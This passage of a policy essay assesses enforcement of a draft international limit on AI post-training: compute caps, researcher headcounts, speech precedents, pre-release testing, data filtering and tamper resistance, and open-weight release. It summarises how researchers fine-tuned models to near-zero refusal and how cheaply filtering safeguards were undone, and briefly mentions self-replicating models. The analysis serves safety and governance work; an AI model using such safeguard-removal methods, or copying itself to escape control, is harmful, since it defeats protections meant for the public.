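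Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a compute cap might itself slow the discovery of methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team also found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But Barnett, in an earlier study cited by Scher, traced the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, for about half of them. Nobody would inspect a cluster of that size under the draft. Post-training ideas may take even less compute to test, since a modifier starts with a finished model. The s1 experiment, for example, took seven chip-hours.

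An imperfect ban can still help. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the logarithm of efficiency grows in proportion to effort, then at 10% of the effort, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would shrink to 12% and a sixtyfold gain to about 50%. Even at 50% a year, it would take nine years to make up a factor of 40. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the first researchers in a field usually find more than the last ones added, and those who carried on might be the most capable.

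### How many people do this work

Scher and colleagues argue that a ban is enforceable partly because so few people can advance frontier AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They arrived at this range by counting several groups:

| Group | Their estimate |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI lab would trust with a very expensive training run | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
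| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | About a million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 contributors credited on six model families, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. That count includes people who do post-training at the companies behind those models, but not people who modify models elsewhere. It leaves out Cursor and Thomson Reuters, which both exceeded the draft's post-training cap, and most of the people who share modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face.

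The estimate is much too low as a count of people who can use post-training methods. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025. If only one in a hundred could fine-tune a model, that would be 80,000 people, and hosted services are steadily lowering the skill required. Article VIII restricts research, however, so the more relevant count is the number of people who could invent a method worth restricting. Conference attendance is a better guide to that number than company staff lists, since students and academics can test post-training ideas cheaply. It suggests a number near the top of the draft's range, or a little above it. Monitoring 70,000 people in dozens of countries would be very different from monitoring 5,000 employees of a few companies.

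Article IX relies mainly on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors stationed in high-risk organisations. These methods are much better suited to monitoring former employees of OpenAI or DeepSeek, whom inspectors could identify, than a self-taught programmer with a rented server. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the collection of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". In his later catalogue, he favours whistleblowers and intelligence work for finding secret projects, and automated code review for known organisations, but he remains uncertain how well the ban could be verified.

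These headcounts also assume that people do the research. Scher and Barnett warn that AI systems may take over much of it, in which case governments would have to monitor what the models were working on. Since inference needs few chips, an open model capable of inventing training methods would be very hard to control.

### Free expression and the breadth of a ban

Governments have restricted ideas before. Under the American "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The government also used arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996. The ruling in one resulting case, *Bernstein v. United States*, was later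 withdrawn, though people often cite it as having established that computer code is protected speech. Scher concluded in his talk that the constitutional position remains ambiguous.

Encryption is a closer precedent for post-training than nuclear weapons design, because many private researchers understood encryption software and wanted to use it, while nuclear weapons designs belonged to governments and had few civilian uses. A ban on publishing training algorithms would affect thousands of ordinary papers, and American researchers would almost certainly challenge it in court. Governments could also use the ban's enforcement powers against other targets. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the risks.

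Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, reasoning that most researchers want lawful jobs. Restricting funding raises fewer constitutional problems than restricting publication. In 2014 the US government stopped paying for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, without banning them. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 by funding peaceful projects for former Soviet weapons scientists. Neither measure would stop a hobbyist, but both could slow the flow of new methods from universities and companies.

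The most defensible restriction on post-training research would be narrow. Governments could require review before publication for methods that save a lot of compute across many unrelated tasks, and for methods of training large models over scattered machines. They could leave known methods, single-purpose work and small experiments unrestricted, and explicitly exempt safety researchers, with confidential review for results that also raise general ability. Small improvements would still add up, so the agency would need to lower the FLOP cap from time to time, which Scher and colleagues already allow for.

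## Limits set before a model is released

After release, anyone with a copy of a model can modify it, so limits on post-training have to apply to many people. Before release, only the developer has to act. It can change the model, test what others could turn it into, or withhold the weights. Barnett treats the loss of this opportunity as one of the main ways governments could become unable to restrain AI.

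### Barnett's argument

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cause governments to lose this ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates five "almost impossible" to reverse: the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, the release of models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help, continued progress in methods, and entirely new approaches to AI.

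His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help to build a system that does so, and models that someone could modify into either kind. A developer therefore can't clear a model for release just by showing that the published version is safe.

Release matters because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even the largest open models would fit in a cluster small enough to stay undeclared under MIRI's limits. To stop people from running a dangerous public model, governments would have to monitor small clusters too.

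If a developer shared weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. Even if the developer keeps the model closed, training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and a government can't prove to a rival that the company has deleted them all. Barnett would therefore prefer that nobody trained such models. If somebody did, he would have governments monitor how the developer used the model and watch for theft.

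The definition is weak because it sets no limit on the modifier's budget. With enough further training, a modifier could turn almost any model into something much more capable, so a strict reading would rule out releasing harmless models too. Methods also improve after release, so a modification that is too expensive today may be affordable in three years.

Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie and that governments may notice one only after crossing it. He sees this as a reason to act early, but the steps he recommends for now do not include a ban on open releases. The closest is mandatory reporting of new capabilities, so that officials would at least know about a dangerous model before its developer published it.

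### Testing what an attacker could make

A developer can estimate this risk by modifying its own model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. At the prices and utilisation used earlier, $1 million buys about 5×10²³ FLOP, five times the MIRI draft's post-training cap.

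The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The team then trained versions for biology and for hacking.

For biology, the model was trained with a web browser on a mixture of public, internal and synthetic questions. It improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, on one of the company's tests and lower on the rest. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

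The hacking version trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with a command line and a browser. It did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where a model must chain many steps, no version solved any task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon.

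OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Testing a model after deliberate tampering gives a much better basis for a release decision than testing only the released version. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, and only gpt-oss had a report on such tests. Other developers may have run them without publishing the results.

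Wallace and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could help the model to improve AI itself, the third risk that OpenAI tracks. They thought the model was far from the danger level and unlikely to gain much from a little more training, since OpenAI had already given it extensive reinforcement learning. Cursor later got large gains from another model that had already had reinforcement learning, by adding continued pre-training and a great deal of compute. A worst-case test is reliable only if its assumptions about the attacker's budget and methods are realistic.

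Wallace and colleagues also judged the model partly by its marginal risk, meaning how much it added to what people could already do with other open models. This measure is reasonable for one release but works badly for a series. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 3 points better than the last, each can truthfully call its contribution small, although the best public model has gained 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

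### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological threats. A program searched each training document for terms from a blocklist. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks. In one version, the filter removed the rest. In another, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

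The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities. It then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The filtering largely held, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pre-training.

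That attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one, and suggest that suitable data may be harder to get than compute. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to build, though the dataset contains only fairly harmless material.

Filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the missing information. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, helped prevent this, but none of the combinations tested worked against fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Filtering also seems to work better for precise scientific knowledge than for attitudes, such as a willingness to produce abusive text.

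Better filters could reduce the loss of useful abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, their filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to training with about 30 times less compute. Both methods worked better on larger models, but even the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

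OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving the data is a much weaker step than removing nearly all of it. This suggests that a rule requiring developers to "filter" would mean little unless it also set a standard for the result.

### Training a model to resist modification

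Developers may also try to make a finished model hard to change, either by training it to lose a particular kind of knowledge or by simulating attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. In their own tests, these models often resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

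Building in the resistance during pre-training may work better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of these documents in a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker would need to make the model as good at such text as an unfiltered one. At 1.03 billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with the added steps, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold at a ninth of that size, so it may keep growing with model size.

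The table converts these tests into FLOP with the European Commission's formula.

| Safeguard tested | Parameters | Fine-tuning by the attacker | FLOP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | 1.3×10¹⁹ | Safeguard largely held |
| Filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens | 6×10¹⁴ | Attacker matched the unfiltered model |
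| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 1.3×10¹⁶ | Attacker matched the unfiltered model |

The results for filtering look contradictory, probably because the researchers measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical article. A model can get better at predicting the next word quite quickly by learning the vocabulary and style.

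On a single H100 running at 30% of full speed, the attack on the suppressed model would take less than a minute. Attacking a larger model would take longer, but even the 305-million-token attack uses less than 1/700 of the compute at which the MIRI draft would require approval. A post-training cap therefore would not protect these safeguards. They have to make the attacker's data hard to find or raise the compute an attack requires by several orders of magnitude.

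### Gains in general ability

Filtering and suppression work when the target is a body of facts that ordinary users rarely need, such as how to handle particular pathogens. They don't work against someone who modifies a model to write better software or finish longer tasks, because the developer wants the model to have those abilities. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

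A developer could also use filtering to limit a broad skill. For example, Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data. This would probably make the model worse at AI research, but it would also remove one of the main reasons people buy AI models. A modifier could add code back through continued pre-training, which Cursor has done on a large scale, unless a post-training cap prevented it. A cap would help much more here than with dangerous facts, because teaching a broad skill takes far more data and compute.

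Worst-case tests can cover general ability if the tester chooses suitable tasks. The tester also has to choose how much compute to use, and an enforced cap on post-training would set that amount. If nobody could lawfully use more than 10²³ FLOP to modify a model, the developer could use that much itself, measure the result and decide whether to release the model. Without a cap, the developer has to guess how much compute others will use, which could range from what a student has to what a company with Cursor's resources has.

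When a model fails such a test, the developer's main option is to withhold the weights or delay their release. Casper and colleagues describe intermediate steps, such as giving a small group access first or running part of the model on the developer's servers. These steps let a developer find problems while it can still change its plans. Some technical versions of these steps are far from ready. Current methods for running a model in encrypted form, for example, can handle tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has.

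### The case for continued release

A limit on release would hinder outside research as well as a few companies' plans. Researchers outside the large laboratories need a model's weights to study its internal workings, retrain it and check its developer's claims. Much of the public evidence about post-training comes from such work, including the s1 experiment and the studies in the dispute over what reinforcement learning teaches. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal tests miss.

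Open weights also let smaller firms compete. Cursor, for example, couldn't have built Composer 2 as quickly without Kimi K2.5. Özcan and colleagues report that the code-sharing site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They also cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that estimate isn't about AI models, and they acknowledge that direct evidence on the economic effect of open weights is limited.

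Independence may be the most important benefit of open models. Their users don't depend on a vendor to keep a model running, as users of o4-mini did. Countries can gain independence too. Özcan and colleagues describe how France sees Mistral, its leading AI developer, as a route to sovereignty in AI. If only a few American and Chinese companies had strong models, they and their governments could decide who used AI and on what terms. Although their paper is about the risks of open models, Casper and colleagues favour a mixture of open and closed ones and warn that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed.

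Supporters can also argue that withholding a model achieves little when a similar one is already public. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Meanwhile DeepSeek published an updated R1, which Özcan and colleagues say scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the risks Anthropic was worried about, but one company's restraint doesn't stop its competitors from publishing their own models.

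This last argument is strong for models about as capable as those already public, but it weakens as new models surpass them. Some of the harms have already occurred. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. On balance, the case for release seems convincing for most models, including most that businesses want to adapt. It is weakest for the first public model that would give novices serious help with weapons, because the benefits of releasing it could wait while society prepared, and the harm could not be undone.

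Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which a developer may release a model's weights once it has shown that it can manage the risks. They want AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and test methods, which each company now sets for itself. Someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### What governments had decided by mid-2025

Özcan and colleagues reviewed government policy in July 2025 and found no common international position on open weights.

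| Government | Rules in July 2025 | Attitude to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary risk guidelines; President Trump had revoked the 2023 order on reporting | A senior White House adviser wanted the country to lead in open-weight AI |
| China | 2023 rules on generative AI services, covering open and closed models and aimed mainly at content, intellectual property and users' rights | Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly published their weights, though it was unclear whether the government would always approve |
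| European Union | The AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models | The same core safety measures for open and closed models, with more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before an open release |

The EU came closest to setting a limit before release. Developers cannot easily monitor a model once others have downloaded it, so under the EU's code they should do more beforehand and explain the risks to later users.

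The United States and China both had commercial and strategic reasons to encourage open models. American officials could see them as a way to spread American technology, and Chinese companies had gained users worldwide by publishing theirs. Özcan and colleagues thought the United States might eventually encourage the open release of models up to a certain level of ability and protect the most advanced ones as national security assets. China had a similar incentive to hold back its best models if they became strategically valuable. Each country would adopt such restrictions for its own advantage, but they could also give the two governments something to negotiate about.

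### Models released before and after an agreement

The table compares the tools a government would have for models already public when an agreement began with the tools it would have for models not yet released.

| Tool | Already public | Not yet released |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or suppression during pre-training | Too late | Available if training has not finished |
| Worst-case testing | Can show which public models need the most attention | Can lead the developer to change, delay or cancel the release |
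| Withholding the weights | Too late | Available |
| Removal from hosting sites | Makes copies harder to find | Rarely needed if the developer withholds the weights |
| Caps on post-training and rules for fine-tuning services | Available, with the gaps at small clusters | Available if others later get the weights |
| Monitoring of people who run the model | Possible but very intrusive | Limited to the developer while the model stays closed |

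Controlling public models depends almost entirely on limiting further training. The MIRI draft therefore counts any training of an older model as post-training and gives it the lower ceiling.

Under that draft, safeguards before release would matter less for new models at first. Its overall limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a fifth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, so the first legal models would probably be weaker than those already public. If methods kept improving threefold a year, developers could train a model as capable as gpt-oss-120b within the limit after about a year and a half. Safeguards before release would then become important for new models too. Under a looser agreement, or none, they are important from the start.

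The draft's ceiling on new training would not affect closed models finished before the agreement. If a company released the weights of a leading closed model, or a thief published them, people who modify open models would have a much stronger one to start from. An agreement would therefore need to ban the release of these models and require strict security for their weights. Because few companies hold such models, the ban would be much easier to enforce than a limit on everyone who downloads a public model.
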